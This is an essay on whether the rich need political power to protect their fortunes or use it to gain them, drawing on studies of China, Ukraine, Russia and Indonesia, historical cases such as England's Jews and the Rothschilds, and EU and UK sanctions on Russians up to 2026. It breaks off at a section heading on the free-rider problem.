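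Hou spent 16 months in five provinces and interviewed 106 entrepreneurs, officials and scholars. She also used a national survey of private entrepreneurs, in which those with seats spent 25 percent less on informal payments to local officials than those without. The seats may not explain this difference, because people who win them differ from people who don't. An entrepreneur with friends in the provincial government might pay fewer bribes and also find it easier to get a seat, even if the seat itself didn't reduce the bribes he paid.

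Her field experiments avoid this problem. She sent officials realistic messages from citizens and varied whether the sender had connections to formal institutions such as the legislature. Officials were 35 percent more likely to answer senders with these connections. Hou (2019) reports in *Legislator Status and Political Capital*, a chapter of her later book, that Communist Party membership gave entrepreneurs no such advantage. Tens of millions of people belong to the party, so an official can probably infer little from membership about whom the sender knows. But the experiments measured only whether officials replied, and those who did may still take bribes.

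The University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Study of Contemporary China (CSCC) reports that Hou opened a talk by asking who would pay $300,000 for a seat in a rubber-stamp legislature. *Protection from Predation* (Hou 2019), another chapter of the book, compares the cost to an insurance premium. If the seat lasts five years, it costs $60,000 a year. A 25 percent saving on informal payments would cover this only if the entrepreneur would otherwise pay at least $240,000 a year. But if his company is worth $10 million, the seat is also worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the company by at least 0.6 percentage points. At that price, insurance against outright seizure is a more likely reason to buy than a discount on bribes. Hou finds that entrepreneurs with seats are less likely to suffer severe expropriation.

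She concentrates on losses, so her results don't show how much new business a seat brings. Some evidence comes from the national legislature, the National People's Congress. The political scientist David Szakonyi reports in *Renting Elected Office* (2016) that a study by Rory Truex found little sign that companies with members there influenced policy. Investors still paid more for these companies' shares, apparently because they took membership as a sign of good standing.

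### Ukrainian oligarchs and their allies

In Ukraine, holding office seems to have protected the fortunes of the very rich less well than indirect influence did. Markus and Charnysh (2015), in *Oligarchs, State, and Wealth Defense in Unconsolidated Democracies*, followed 177 oligarchs from 2006 to 2012. Neither holding power directly nor having assets that were easy to move helped oligarchs protect their fortunes against shocks, but backing political parties and owning media did. Markus and Charnysh's explanation is that indirect influence is more flexible. An oligarch who becomes a minister ties himself publicly to one government, and his rivals can punish him when it falls. An oligarch who funds a party or owns a television channel can change sides or deny having taken one.

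The result for mobile assets is surprising, since an owner who can move his money abroad should have less to fear from the state. One possible reason is that some of the shocks were not political. The period included the 2008 financial crisis, when an oligarch could have lost half the value of his shares even if he had moved them to London.

Oligarchs who own television channels may be more capable or better connected than those who don't, and their fortunes might have held up anyway. Markus and Charnysh also find that party support and media ownership increased wealth, so these oligarchs may have lost as much as the others in a crisis and made it back through political favours. That would look the same as protection when fortunes are measured at only two dates.

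Silviya Nitsova (2025), in *Oligarchic Networks of Influence and Legislatures in Developing Democracies*, doubts that money buys politicians' obedience as reliably as Markus and Charnysh assume. Where many oligarchs compete to fund politicians, a politician can take one sponsor's money and then switch to a better sponsor, and he may also owe favours to several sponsors who want different things. Nitsova argues that many oligarchs avoid the exposure of sitting in parliament themselves and instead place relatives, friends, managers or old business partners there.

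She traced these people in the parliaments elected in 2014 and 2019 through shared companies, charities, party offices and family ties, and interviewed politicians, officials and journalists in Kyiv. In each parliament, more than 20 percent of members were oligarchs or had direct or indirect connections to one. About 77 percent of the members elected in 2019 were new to parliament, as were 58 percent of the oligarchs' allies, so the oligarchs had replaced many of their allies but kept their presence in parliament.

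An oligarch can hold political power without running for office himself, through an ally who owes him his career. Markus and Charnysh's finding that direct power did not help may therefore have little bearing on this kind of power.

Nitsova's study of parliamentary votes suggests that oligarchs use office more to gain wealth than to protect it, though she did not study their fortunes. Oligarchs in parliament and their allies were less likely than other members to support bills that made state purchasing more transparent or promoted competition, and more likely to support bills that reversed such reforms. These reforms could deprive an owner of contracts or a monopoly, but they do not threaten his title to his factory. Oligarchs and their allies also tended to oppose anti-corruption measures, but this is harder to interpret, because an oligarch might fear that a rival would use the investigators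 against him. Nitsova's regressions account for several other influences on voting, but a member who once managed an oligarch's company may still oppose such bills out of conviction or to protect himself.

Better evidence that connections protect ownership in Ukraine is that oligarchs with ties to the government of the day were much less likely to disguise what they owned. *The Oligarch Vanishes*, by Earle, Shpak and colleagues, found this by matching journalists' reports of what oligarchs controlled with official records of who owned each firm. More than two-thirds of the oligarchs' firms had some form of disguised ownership, such as a proxy, a shell company or an offshore firm. Disguising ownership costs money and makes a company harder to sell, so connected owners probably did less of it because they felt safer. They might also have had less need to hide from the tax authorities, which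 would be income defence rather than property defence.

### Russian companies after close elections

The best-known measurement of gains is Szakonyi's study of whether a seat in a Russian regional legislature enriches a politician's company. Companies whose directors win elections may be better run to begin with, so he compared companies whose directors had barely won with companies whose directors had barely lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. He found little difference between the groups in the 21 characteristics of candidates and companies that he checked.

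His data cover 2,720 companies linked to 1,976 candidates between 2004 and 2011. Over a term in office, revenue grew by roughly 60 percent more at the winners' companies than at the losers', and profit margins by about 15 percentage points more. The published version, *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2017), extends the data to 2013 and reports the same figures.

These estimates are imprecise because few companies were in close races. Only 445 had a director who won or lost by less than 10 points, and only 89 had one within 2 points. Among the 445, the margin of error for the revenue gain runs from about 25 percent to more than 150 percent. The effect on profit also looks too large to be typical. The median company had revenue of 80 million rubles, about $2.7 million, and the median profit was 925,000 rubles, so an ordinary company earned about 1 percent on its sales. A seat in a regional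 assembly probably didn't raise that to 16 percent for most companies, and a few very large winners may account for much of the average.

Losing might also have hurt the losers' companies, which would exaggerate the winners' gain. Szakonyi checked this by matching both groups with similar companies whose directors had never run. Revenue at the winners' companies grew by 20 to 30 percent more than at their matches, while the losers' companies did slightly better than theirs. The gains therefore seem real but perhaps smaller than 60 percent. Matching is weaker evidence than a close election, though, because owners who run for office may be more ambitious than those who don't.

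He then looked for the source of the money. Winners' companies did not pay lower tax rates or borrow more, but they seem to have won three to five times as much in state contracts. That estimate comes from samples of only 39 to 79 companies, and in the largest sample the difference could be due to chance.

Szakonyi's example is Aleksandr Shpeter, who ran the Tomsk Housing Construction Company in Siberia. In 2006 he worried about builders arriving from Moscow and Turkey, and the next year he won a seat in the regional legislature. After the 2008 financial crisis, builders who wanted new contracts had to get onto an official list of preferred developers. By 2013 the company had 42 percent of the local market, and an opposition politician complained that Shpeter and another deputy had taken practically every free building plot in the city. The company may have succeeded partly because it was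 larger than its competitors when the crisis came.

Some of the benefit was probably protection. Deputies told Szakonyi that officials harassed companies whose directors had failed to win a seat. When a director did win, companies with assets that are hard to move, such as those in mining, farming and manufacturing, increased their revenue about as much as other companies did, but their profit margins rose somewhat more. Szakonyi takes this as a sign that officials had stopped imposing costs on them. Mining, manufacturing and utility companies were also more likely than retailers to put up candidates for United Russia, the ruling party, which fits the idea that owners who cannot move their assets need a political patron.

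*Businesspeople in Elected Office* finds that a seat was worth much less when many other businesspeople won seats in the same legislature. This suggests that office mattered more for gaining wealth than for protecting it. Connected companies compete for a fixed number of state contracts, so each gets less when there are more of them, but protection from a greedy tax inspector should not lose much value when other companies have it too.

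Shelton and Tuzova's *Estimating the Productivity Cost of Crony Capitalism in Russia* covers a much larger set of firms, about 60,000 a year from 2003 to 2011. Around 900 a year had an executive, director or large shareholder who held political office or belonged to Vladimir Putin's personal network. These firms produced 9.5 percent less value than other firms from the same capital and labour. They seem to have had easier access to capital, and a firm that can raise capital cheaply will buy machines that others would consider a waste of money. After close elections, the winners' firms faced fewer obstacles to raising capital and selling their output than the losers' firms did.

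Shelton and Tuzova also calculated that if every Russian firm had these advantages, total output would have been 28.8 percent higher in 2010 and 31.3 percent higher in 2011. This assumes that every firm could have them at once, which is possible if connections mostly spare firms from obstructive officials, but not if they mostly bring contracts that would otherwise have gone to other firms.

### Suharto's health and Indonesian share prices

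Share prices can show what a political connection is worth to a very large company. In a 2001 study, the economist Raymond Fisman found that when rumours spread that Indonesia's President Suharto was ill, shares in companies close to him fell further than shares in other companies. The rumours make a good test because they concerned the possible loss of a patron and had nothing to do with how well any company was run.

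But a fall in share price can reflect lost favours, lost protection or both. Suppose a company's shares fall 20 percent on such a rumour. Investors may expect a new president to cancel its monopoly, cutting its profits by a fifth. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the shares would fall by the same amount if investors thought the company's yearly chance of expropriation had risen from zero to 1.25 percent. A company that has made money from a dictator's favours may also need his protection because accepting them gives his successor an excuse to take them back.

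### Why the rich may want weak courts

The formula behind Sonin's result that the rich may prefer weak courts shows how spending on defence can bring gains. In his model, θ measures how much private protection matters and is zero when the state protects everyone fully. Suppose owner i puts kᵢ of his wealth into production and hᵢ into private protection. His productive capital after everyone has finished taking from everyone else is

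k̃ᵢ = g · kᵢ · hᵢ^θ

The factor g is the same for all owners and keeps the total unchanged, so whatever one owner gains from the taking, others lose. When θ is above zero, an owner who spends nothing on protection loses everything. Every owner therefore spends something, and all of that spending is waste for society.

The table illustrates the model with two people, one with the median wealth, set at 1, and the other with ten times as much. Wealth follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people have little and a few have a great deal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. Production has constant returns, and people value future income as much as present consumption.

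| | Median person, θ = 0 | Median person, θ = 0.5 | Rich person, θ = 0 | Rich person, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Spending on private protection | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Own investment in production | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Productive capital after the taking | 0.5 | 0.21 | 5 | 6.8 |

With weaker public protection, the rich person and the median person both consume less and pay for private protection. The rich person invests less of his own capital but ends up with more productive capital than before, because he takes some from poorer people. He considers the extra capital worth the lost consumption, while the median person loses both capital and consumption.

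Let θᵢ* be the level of θ that owner i would choose, and wᵢ his wealth. Sonin proves that a richer owner never wants better public protection than a poorer one:

if wᵢ ≥ wⱼ, then θᵢ* ≥ θⱼ*

Everyone with wealth at or below a threshold, w̲, has θᵢ* = 0, and everyone above it has θᵢ* > 0. In the illustration, w̲ is about 7.4 times the median. The person with ten times the median wants θ to be about 0.5, while someone with fifty times the median wants about 2.5. Even the richer of the two wants a limit on θ, because as it rises he has to pay for more protection himself, and because people who expect to lose their capital invest less, which leaves less to take.

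Very few people are rich enough to want weak property protection. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of wealth, Sonin's condition puts w̲, the wealth above which people want weak protection, at σ + 1/σ standard deviations above the median. That sum is always at least 2, so at most about 2.3 percent of people can want weak protection, however unequal the country is. They would lose a fair vote overwhelmingly. To keep the courts weak, they need far more political influence than their numbers would give them, so they have a reason to seek it that is unrelated to fear of losing property.

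In the model, when a progressive tax on capital rises, owners rich enough to lose by it want weaker public protection, so that they can take back through the courts what they lose to the treasury. If these owners decide how well the courts work, a government that raises taxes to help the poor may leave the poor more exposed to theft. Easy money such as oil income or foreign aid also makes matters worse, because owners build up private protection to compete for it and can then use that protection against other people's businesses.

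What Russian oligarchs have wanted partly fits the model. Markus (2017), in *The Atlas That has Not Shrugged*, finds that they want accountable political leaders and better relations with the West, but not the full rule of law. Competition for favours also keeps them from confronting Putin together. But Sonin quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz as observing that oligarchs began to demand the rule of law as their special influence over Russia's rulers faded. In the model, an owner does this once he can no longer win a fight over property.

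The model's main omission is a ruler who takes property himself. Only private owners take from one another, and private protection always works better for the rich. Khodorkovsky had more private protection than almost anyone in Russia, but it was useless against the state. Guriev and Sonin's later model of oligarchs and dictators adds such a ruler, and its oligarchs may tolerate weak law enforcement because they fear a strong enforcer. The first model explains the preference for weak enforcement by gain, and the second explains it by protection.

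### Judges who favour the stronger side

*The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) models a court system in which one person can damage or take another's investment, the victim can sue, and both sides can offer the judge a bribe. A judge who accepts a bribe and then rules against the briber faces punishment because the briber can expose him, and a powerful briber can do him more harm than a weak one.

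Let Z_D be the harm that the defendant could do to the judge, Z_P the harm that the plaintiff could do, and V the value the judge places on ruling correctly. A guilty defendant wins if

Z_D − Z_P > V

Suppose that V, the judge's attachment to the law, is 3 and the victim's power is 2. A defendant with a power of 6 wins by paying a bribe of 5, because the gap in power of 4 is greater than V. A defendant with a power of 4 loses, but the victim still has to pay a bribe of 1 to get the ruling he deserves. If both sides were equally powerful, the victim would always win, though he might still have to pay a bribe.

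A person who becomes more powerful is therefore harder to rob, because he would win in court, and can also rob more people, because they would lose. Victims don't know in advance how honest their judge will be, so many who are much weaker than the offender never sue. When the sums are large, an offender who gains 60 cents for each dollar his victim loses will go ahead if he thinks his chance of winning in court is better than 40 percent.

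If judges are so honest that no difference in power between litigants can sway them, powerful people can no longer take property through the courts, and weak people no longer need a patron to keep theirs. But the powerful would lose from such a reform and are best able to prevent it. Glaeser and colleagues think public anger can overcome their resistance. They give the example of the United States, where corruption by newly rich industrialists in the late nineteenth century led to demands for reform in the Progressive Era. They also report that inequality harms economic growth more in countries where the rule of law is weak, as their model predicts, although other differences between the countries might explain this result.

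### Why safe property does not remove the motive

Honest courts can stop an owner from taking his neighbour's factory, but protecting private property does not stop him from using political office to win state contracts, licences and subsidies. If a seat in parliament raises an asset's income by 10 percent, the asset's value rises by 10 percent even when there is no risk of seizure. An owner who enters politics for such gains may have even more reason to stay once his property is safe, because he can then expect to keep what he gains.

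Szakonyi's results suggest that better political institutions can make a seat in the legislature more valuable to a company. In the more democratic half of Russia's regions, winning a seat increased a company's profit margin by about 22 percentage points, compared with 8 in the less democratic half. He suggests that a seat is worth more when the legislature has real control over budgets and rules. Each half contains fewer than 250 companies, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it counts against Gehlbach and colleagues' account, in which businessmen have less to gain from office where officials answer to voters.

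The reforms that reduce the gains from office and connections differ from those that protect property. They include open bidding for state contracts and licences that officials must grant to anyone who meets the conditions. In Ukraine, oligarchs and their allies in parliament tended to vote against similar reforms.

China may soon offer a test of which motive matters more. *How the Private Sector Promotion Law Reshaped China's Property Rights Protection Framework* (2025) argues that a new law makes the protection of private companies an enforceable right, rather than a policy that officials can apply as they like. It is uncertain whether local officials will obey the law. If they do, entrepreneurs who buy seats mainly for protection should stop paying $300,000 for one. If extortion declines and seats stay just as expensive, the buyers probably want something other than protection.

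## What happened to rich groups shut out of politics

Chinese entrepreneurs can buy a seat in a legislature, but other rich people have lived under governments that barred them from office. Some of them lost their fortunes, but others passed their money on for generations, which suggests that people can keep a fortune without political power.

Political power differs from legal standing, which is the ability to own property, make contracts and enforce both in court. A foreign shareholder, for example, has legal standing in a country where he has no vote. AI agents currently have no legal standing anywhere. Standing can also be partial, since a court may protect an owner from his neighbours but not from the government.

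The table compares six hand-picked groups. They are well known because their losses were dramatic or their fortunes were very large, so they cannot be used to estimate how often owners shut out of politics lose their wealth.

| Group | What kept them out of politics | Main property | Main protector | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's Jews | Their religion and their status as the king's property | Loans and houses | The king | Most of their wealth to taxes from the 1240s, then houses and loans in 1290 |
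| Uganda's Asians | Most were not citizens | Shops, factories and estates | The colonial government, until 1962 | Nearly everything in 1972, though some recovered it later |
| Chinese Indonesian tycoons | Official discrimination | Banks, mills and forestry companies | Suharto | Some of their largest companies after 1998 |
| Quaker bankers | Oaths, until 1833 | Banks | The courts | Fines and goods before 1689, little afterwards |
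| The Rothschilds in Britain | A Christian oath, until 1858 | Bonds and bullion | The courts, and governments that needed loans | Nothing substantial to the British state |
| Russian owners in Europe | Most were foreigners | Shares, houses, yachts and bank deposits | The courts | The use of their property from 2022, but not ownership |

### England's Jews

Jews began to settle in England soon after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest and the guilds did not admit Jews, so the richest Jews were mostly moneylenders. A twelfth-century legal text declared that Jews and everything they owned belonged to the king. No Jew could seek the protection of another powerful man without the king's permission. In return, the king sheltered Jews in his castles and enforced their loans.

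The king of England had a financial reason to protect Jewish lenders, because he could tax them. In 1190 a mob in York attacked the city's Jews, about 150 of whom died, and burned the records of what people owed them. The Crown then ordered officials to keep duplicate records of such debts. By the end of the decade it had a special office, the Exchequer of the Jews, which recorded Jews' taxes and heard their lawsuits. Jewish lenders could sue a knight in the royal courts if he didn't repay them, but no court would protect them from the king.

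Henry III taxed the Jews so heavily in the 1240s and 1250s that he destroyed most of their largest fortunes. His son Edward I banned them from lending at interest in 1275. Meanwhile, courtiers had bought Jewish loans cheaply and used them to take land from indebted knights, who blamed the lenders. By 1290 the Jews had little left for Edward to tax. On 18 July he ordered them all to leave England by 1 November, and that year Parliament granted him a tax worth about £116,000. The Jews could take cash and personal possessions, but Edward kept their houses and the debts people owed them.

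A seat in Parliament would probably not have saved a Jewish lender from expulsion. Many of the knights there owed money to Jews or had relatives who did, and they would have outvoted him. After 1688, however, Parliament included many of the government's creditors. The Jews were safe only while the king gained more by keeping them in England than by expelling them, and his taxes had made them less valuable to him.

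### Uganda's Asians

South Asian labourers came to East Africa in the late nineteenth century to build a railway for the British, and traders followed. By independence in 1962, Uganda's Asian minority dominated its commerce. About 80,000 people of Indian descent lived there in 1972, but only about 23,000 had obtained Ugandan citizenship. Many of the rest held British passports.

In August 1972 Idi Amin, a general who had seized power the year before, gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. His order first covered British subjects, and he soon extended it to citizens of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. For a time he also threatened Asians who were Ugandan citizens. His government took over more than 5,000 firms, farms and estates and gave many of them to soldiers and supporters. Britain eventually admitted about 27,000 of the people he expelled but could not protect the property they left behind.

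Ugandan courts could not protect the Asians' wealth either. In September, while the Asians were preparing to leave, Amin's men abducted Chief Justice Benedicto Kiwanuka from the High Court and killed him. Kiwanuka was African and had once been prime minister, but even a political career like his did not keep a man safe under Amin.

Uganda's economy depended on the Asians, and many of the businesses Amin gave away soon failed. A ruler who must reward his soldiers now may not care much about future tax revenue. Later governments cared more about it, and a 1982 law let former owners reclaim property. The Madhvani family returned and rebuilt their large sugar estate at Kakira, but they had lost it for over a decade. Many smaller owners never went back.

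### Chinese Indonesian tycoons

Suharto closed Indonesia's Chinese schools and kept ethnic Chinese out of nearly all public offices, but he helped a few ethnic Chinese businessmen become extremely rich. One was Sudono Salim, who had known Suharto before he became president. Salim and three partners, including Suharto's cousin, built large flour and cement companies, Bogasari and Indocement. Two of Suharto's children held shares in Salim's bank, Bank Central Asia, so the ruling family would have lost money if Salim had lost his fortune.

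The exclusion of Chinese Indonesians from politics may have made Salim a more attractive partner for Suharto. A general or a popular politician with that much money could have challenged Suharto, but a Chinese banker had almost no chance of becoming president. Suharto, a strong ruler in Guriev and Sonin's terms, therefore had little to fear from him. But Salim had no one to protect him if Suharto fell.

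In May 1998, during a severe financial crisis, riots broke out in Jakarta and other cities. More than a thousand people died, and rioters looted or burned thousands of shops and homes, many of them Chinese-owned. A mob attacked Salim's house. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from his bank, and the government took over the bank. Suharto resigned on 21 May.

Salim's family later gave the state its shares in about a hundred companies to settle the bank's debts. This was not clearly expropriation, because the bank had lent heavily to the family's other businesses, and owners can also lose a failed bank where the law treats everyone alike. But the bank's connection with Suharto, which had protected it until then, helped cause the run on it.

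Salim's family kept control of Indofood, the world's largest maker of instant noodles, and his son Anthoni is again among the richest people in Indonesia. Another Chinese Indonesian family, the Hartonos, now owns most of Bank Central Asia. The end of Suharto's rule therefore badly hurt one of his closest business partners but did not destroy Chinese Indonesian wealth in general.

Bob Hasan, who had made his money in plywood, went further into politics than Salim. In March 1998 Suharto made him minister of trade and industry, a post he held for just over two months. After Suharto's fall, a court jailed him for corruption. Having held office could not save him once his patron had gone, though his conviction does not prove that it made him a target, since he may have been guilty.

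### Quaker bankers and the Rothschilds

Quakers, members of a Protestant movement that began in the 1650s, refused to swear oaths because they believed the Bible forbade it. This kept them out of Parliament, where members had to swear an oath before taking their seats, and made it hard for them to give evidence in court. Until the Toleration Act of 1689, magistrates fined and imprisoned them for holding their own services. Afterwards they still lost goods when they refused to pay tithes to the Church of England, but these losses were small for a banker.

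An Act of 1696 improved Quakers' legal standing without giving them political power. It let them make a solemn declaration instead of an oath in civil cases, so they could go to court over a contract or a debt like anyone else, but they could not use the declaration to serve on juries or hold paid government posts. Under these rules, Quaker families built some of Britain's best-known banks, including those that became Barclays and Lloyds, though no Quaker sat in the House of Commons until Joseph Pease took his seat in 1833.

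The Gurneys, a Quaker family from Norwich, lost much of their banking fortune in 1866, when their London firm collapsed after making bad loans. By then Quakers had been able to sit in Parliament for more than thirty years.

Nathan Rothschild came to England from Frankfurt in the late 1790s and later opened a bank in London. He supplied gold for the Duke of Wellington's army in 1814 and 1815. In 1835 he helped arrange a £15 million loan that the government used to compensate slave owners after abolition. When he died the following year, he was one of the richest men in the world, although practising Jews still could not sit in Parliament.

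Voters in the City of London elected Nathan Rothschild's son Lionel to the Commons in 1847. He refused to swear "on the true faith of a Christian", so he could not take his seat. The Commons repeatedly passed bills to change the oath, and the House of Lords rejected them. In 1858 Parliament let each house set its own rules for the oath, and Lionel took his seat that July.

The Quakers and the Rothschilds both had political influence. Quakers had a permanent committee in London that lobbied Parliament, including for the Act of 1696. Ministers who wanted to borrow large sums had to negotiate with Nathan Rothschild, and he could speak to them privately, which most merchants could not do. Someone who thinks large fortunes need political power could therefore argue that the Rothschilds had enough of it without a seat in Parliament.

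Their influence had limits. Lionel had immense wealth and popular support but still waited eleven years to enter Parliament. He may have had more success with matters that ministers could settle in private, such as the terms of a loan. But no one seems to have made a serious attempt to take his fortune, and without such an attempt, it can't be shown that this access saved it. Most Quaker bankers had much less access to ministers than Nathan Rothschild did, and their property was also safe.

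### Russian owners in Europe after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led the European Union and Britain to freeze the property of many rich Russians. Most had no vote in the countries where they kept their houses and yachts. They are an imperfect example of exclusion from politics, because some had political influence in Russia and governments targeted them partly for that reason. But their cases test how far strong courts protect owners from a government that wants to hurt them.

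A freeze leaves the owner with legal title but stops him from selling the asset, spending the money or receiving income from it without permission. Confiscation ends his ownership. *How to Seize a Billion*, a British study, describes the proposed move from freezing to confiscation as making a temporary loss permanent. *From Freeze to Seize*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, warned that confiscation would be far more difficult than freezing. According to an official review for 2022–23, cited in WilmerHale's *Asset freezing and asset seizing under the UK sanctions regime* (2024), Britain had frozen almost £8 billion under its Russian sanctions. The law firm found no standard procedure for confiscating these assets.

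A freeze can still be costly. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the owner of an idle yacht loses about 39 percent of its value if he gets it back after ten years, before counting upkeep. The owner of a frozen deposit loses about 9 percent over the same period if it earns 4 percent interest that he eventually receives. If the freeze never ends, an owner keeps only legal title.

British judges have given ministers a great deal of freedom to impose sanctions. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen and long-time associate of Roman Abramovich, challenged a worldwide freeze on his assets. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him by four to one. The majority held that ministers were better placed than courts to judge whether sanctions would help restrain Russia, and that the government needed to show only that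 freezing his assets might plausibly contribute to the overall effect. They also accepted that the freeze had no end date, because sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work.

The same judgment suggests that staying out of politics does little to protect a fortune. Sergei Naumenko owned a yacht that the government had detained in London since March 2022. The court had no evidence that he had any political role or connections in the Russian government, yet all five judges upheld the detention. They reasoned that he would probably have spent the yacht's charter income in Russia, and that losing a prestigious possession might make him unhappy with the Russian government.

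Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's case. He thought it oppressive that a British citizen needed permission to spend his own money on food, and argued that judges abdicate their responsibility if they let ministers decide whether the ministers' own restrictions are fair. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares his opinion with the dissent in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime case about detention without trial. Later judges preferred that dissent to the majority's view.

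Owners have done somewhat better in the EU's courts. *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* (Pingen, 2025) summarises rulings from May to October 2025 on eight challenges to listings under the EU's Russia sanctions. Three succeeded. Pavel Ezubov won because the Council of the EU, where member governments decide on sanctions, had not shown that he still benefited from his cousin, the oligarch Oleg Deripaska. Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, who had run a steel-pipe company, won because the Council relied on posts he had given up in 2022. His wife then won because the case against her depended on the case against him. Alisher Usmanov, who founded the metals and telecommunications group USM, lost because he still had large business interests in Russia.

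The courts also preserved the owners' ability to sue. When Belgian officials refused to let a Russian-Kyrgyz development fund pay court fees with its frozen money, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law allowed it. In September 2026 the court held that national authorities need solid proof of actual control before they freeze a Russia-linked company's assets, and that Russia's autocratic government is not enough by itself, according to Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026).

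Winning a case did not always free the property. Babel's *The European Union has extended personal sanctions against Russians. Except for one* reports that the Council dropped Ezubov from the list after his victory. But it kept Pumpyanskiy on the list after the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled for him in 2024 and 2025. European Interest's *Brussels has a sanctions problem*, an opinion piece, quotes his lawyers calling this a "perpetuum mobile of illegality". Each decision to renew sanctions is a new legal act, so an owner can win against one and still be sanctioned under the next. The Court of Justice also dismissed appeals by Pumpyanskiy and four other businessmen in other cases in 2026, according to FIU Latvia's *EU Court of Justice upholds sanctions against leading businesspersons operating in Russia* (2026).

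### Leaving the sanctions list by political agreement

On 22 September 2026, a year after Usmanov lost in court, EU governments removed him and Mikhail Fridman, a co-founder of Russia's Alfa Group, from the sanctions list. They also extended sanctions on more than 3,000 other people and organisations for three years. The extension needed the consent of all 27 member states, according to Meduza's *The EU lifted sanctions on Russian billionaires Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman*. France insisted on Usmanov's removal and in return obtained a pardon for a French citizen in Azerbaijan. Luxembourg insisted on removing Fridman, who was suing it for $16 billion over the freezing of his assets.

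Neither Fridman nor Usmanov held office in France or Luxembourg. Each benefited because a government with a veto had something to gain from his removal. Fridman's legal standing helped create that interest, since he could bring a claim large enough to worry a small country. At least two other Russian businessmen now plan to study his case, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in UNN's *Russian billionaires are looking for a way to repeat Fridman and Usmanov's "success"*. Most of the people Bloomberg asked considered the two removals exceptional.

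The case of German Khan, another co-founder of Alfa Group, shows how much this political help mattered. Unlike Fridman, Khan did not have Luxembourg's support. He remained on the list and lost another appeal in November 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Court Rejects Russian Billionaire German Khan’s Sanctions Appeal* (2026). Both men had sold their stakes in an investment firm, A1, to its chief executive in 2022, a sale the Council called a sham when it updated its reasons for keeping Khan on the list. The two men's circumstances may also have differed in other ways.

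Connections that protect an owner from one government can make him a target for another. Abramovich, whose good relations with Putin had helped him keep a fortune in Russia, also remained under EU sanctions. In September 2026, the EU's General Court rejected his third attempt to overturn them (Ayobami, 2026, *Ex-Chelsea owner Abramovich loses third attempt to overturn EU sanctions*).

Roman Abramovich's largest dispute in Britain concerns the £2.5 billion from the 2022 sale of Chelsea football club. He promised the money to victims of the war. The government wants all of it spent in Ukraine, but he has argued that there are victims elsewhere, including in Russia, according to Sports Illustrated's *Roman Abramovich to Face Drastic Action Over Chelsea Sale Funds*. In November 2026 the money was still in his company's account and had earned £102.8 million in interest in the year to June 2025,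 as Gallagher (2026) reports in *Chelsea sale funds earn £103m as government presses Abramovich*. Ministers were threatening to sue to enforce his promise. His lawyers replied that he still owned the money and would fight any attempt to confiscate it.

In Uganda, Amin transferred thousands of businesses within months, whereas the British government was still preparing to argue in court over a single account more than four years after Russia invaded Ukraine. But Abramovich had been unable to spend the money during that time.

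### Legal standing and the state's interest

In these cases, an owner's fate depended less on political office than on whether he could enforce his rights against the government as well as against other people, and on whether the government would lose something if he were ruined.

The Rothschilds in Britain had enforceable rights and a government that gained from their wealth, and they lost nothing substantial to the state. England's Jews and Suharto's business partners had a ruler who gained from their wealth but few rights against him, and they were in danger once he lost interest or power. The Russians had enforceable rights in countries that wanted to put pressure on them, and so far most have lost the use of their property but kept the title. Uganda's Asians had neither protection, and most lost nearly everything within 90 days.

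Six cases are too few to separate these explanations from others. The Rothschilds had branches in five European cities and much of their wealth was easy to move, while a sugar estate in Uganda cannot be moved. Britain was also at peace at home during most of the period. But mobility cannot explain every case, because a medieval moneylender's loans were worthless to him once he left the country whose courts enforced them.

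Quaker bankers kept large fortunes for well over a century without political power, which counts against the claim that every large fortune needs an owner who has it.

But such owners depend on other people to uphold the law. In March 1938 Germany annexed Austria, where another branch of the Rothschild family had a bank. The Gestapo imprisoned its head, Louis de Rothschild, for more than a year and released him only after he signed over the family's Austrian property. His British relatives kept their property. One of his ancestors had sat in the upper house of Austria's parliament, but by 1938 Austria no longer had a parliament or courts that would protect a Jewish owner.

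## What the rich spend on politics where law is strong

American courts protect property well, and few American billionaires hold office. But billionaires can still lose a great deal to a new tax, and in 2026 rich opponents of a proposed wealth tax in California gave almost $380 million to stop it. The measure, Proposition 40, would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. A rival measure, Proposition 42, banned new state taxes on financial assets. On 3 November, voters rejected the tax and passed the ban.

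### Propositions 40 and 42

A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed the tax to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. It would have applied to anyone worth over $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. They would have owed the money in 2027, but could have spread the payments over five years at extra cost. The tax would generally have excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, according to *Proposition 40* (2026) by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

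Proposition 42 amended the state constitution to forbid new state taxes on personal property, which includes shares, business interests and intellectual property but not land or buildings. It also forbids retroactive taxes, except in an emergency. California had no tax on owning financial assets, so the ban cost the state no existing revenue. Its backers designed it to block the tax in Proposition 40, which it would have done if both measures had passed and Proposition 42 had received more votes.

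The ban also makes later wealth taxes harder to pass, because voters can repeal it but the legislature cannot. A San Francisco lawyer quoted in Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* pointed out that a single new amendment could permit a wealth tax and impose one. The union has said it may try again in 2028.

Both results were fairly close. On 10 November, Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported a count of 52.8 to 47.2 percent against the tax. Three days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) reported just over 51 percent in favor of the ban, with about 96 percent of votes counted. These figures are unofficial. The California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026) gives 11 December as the date for certified results.

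### The free-rider problem

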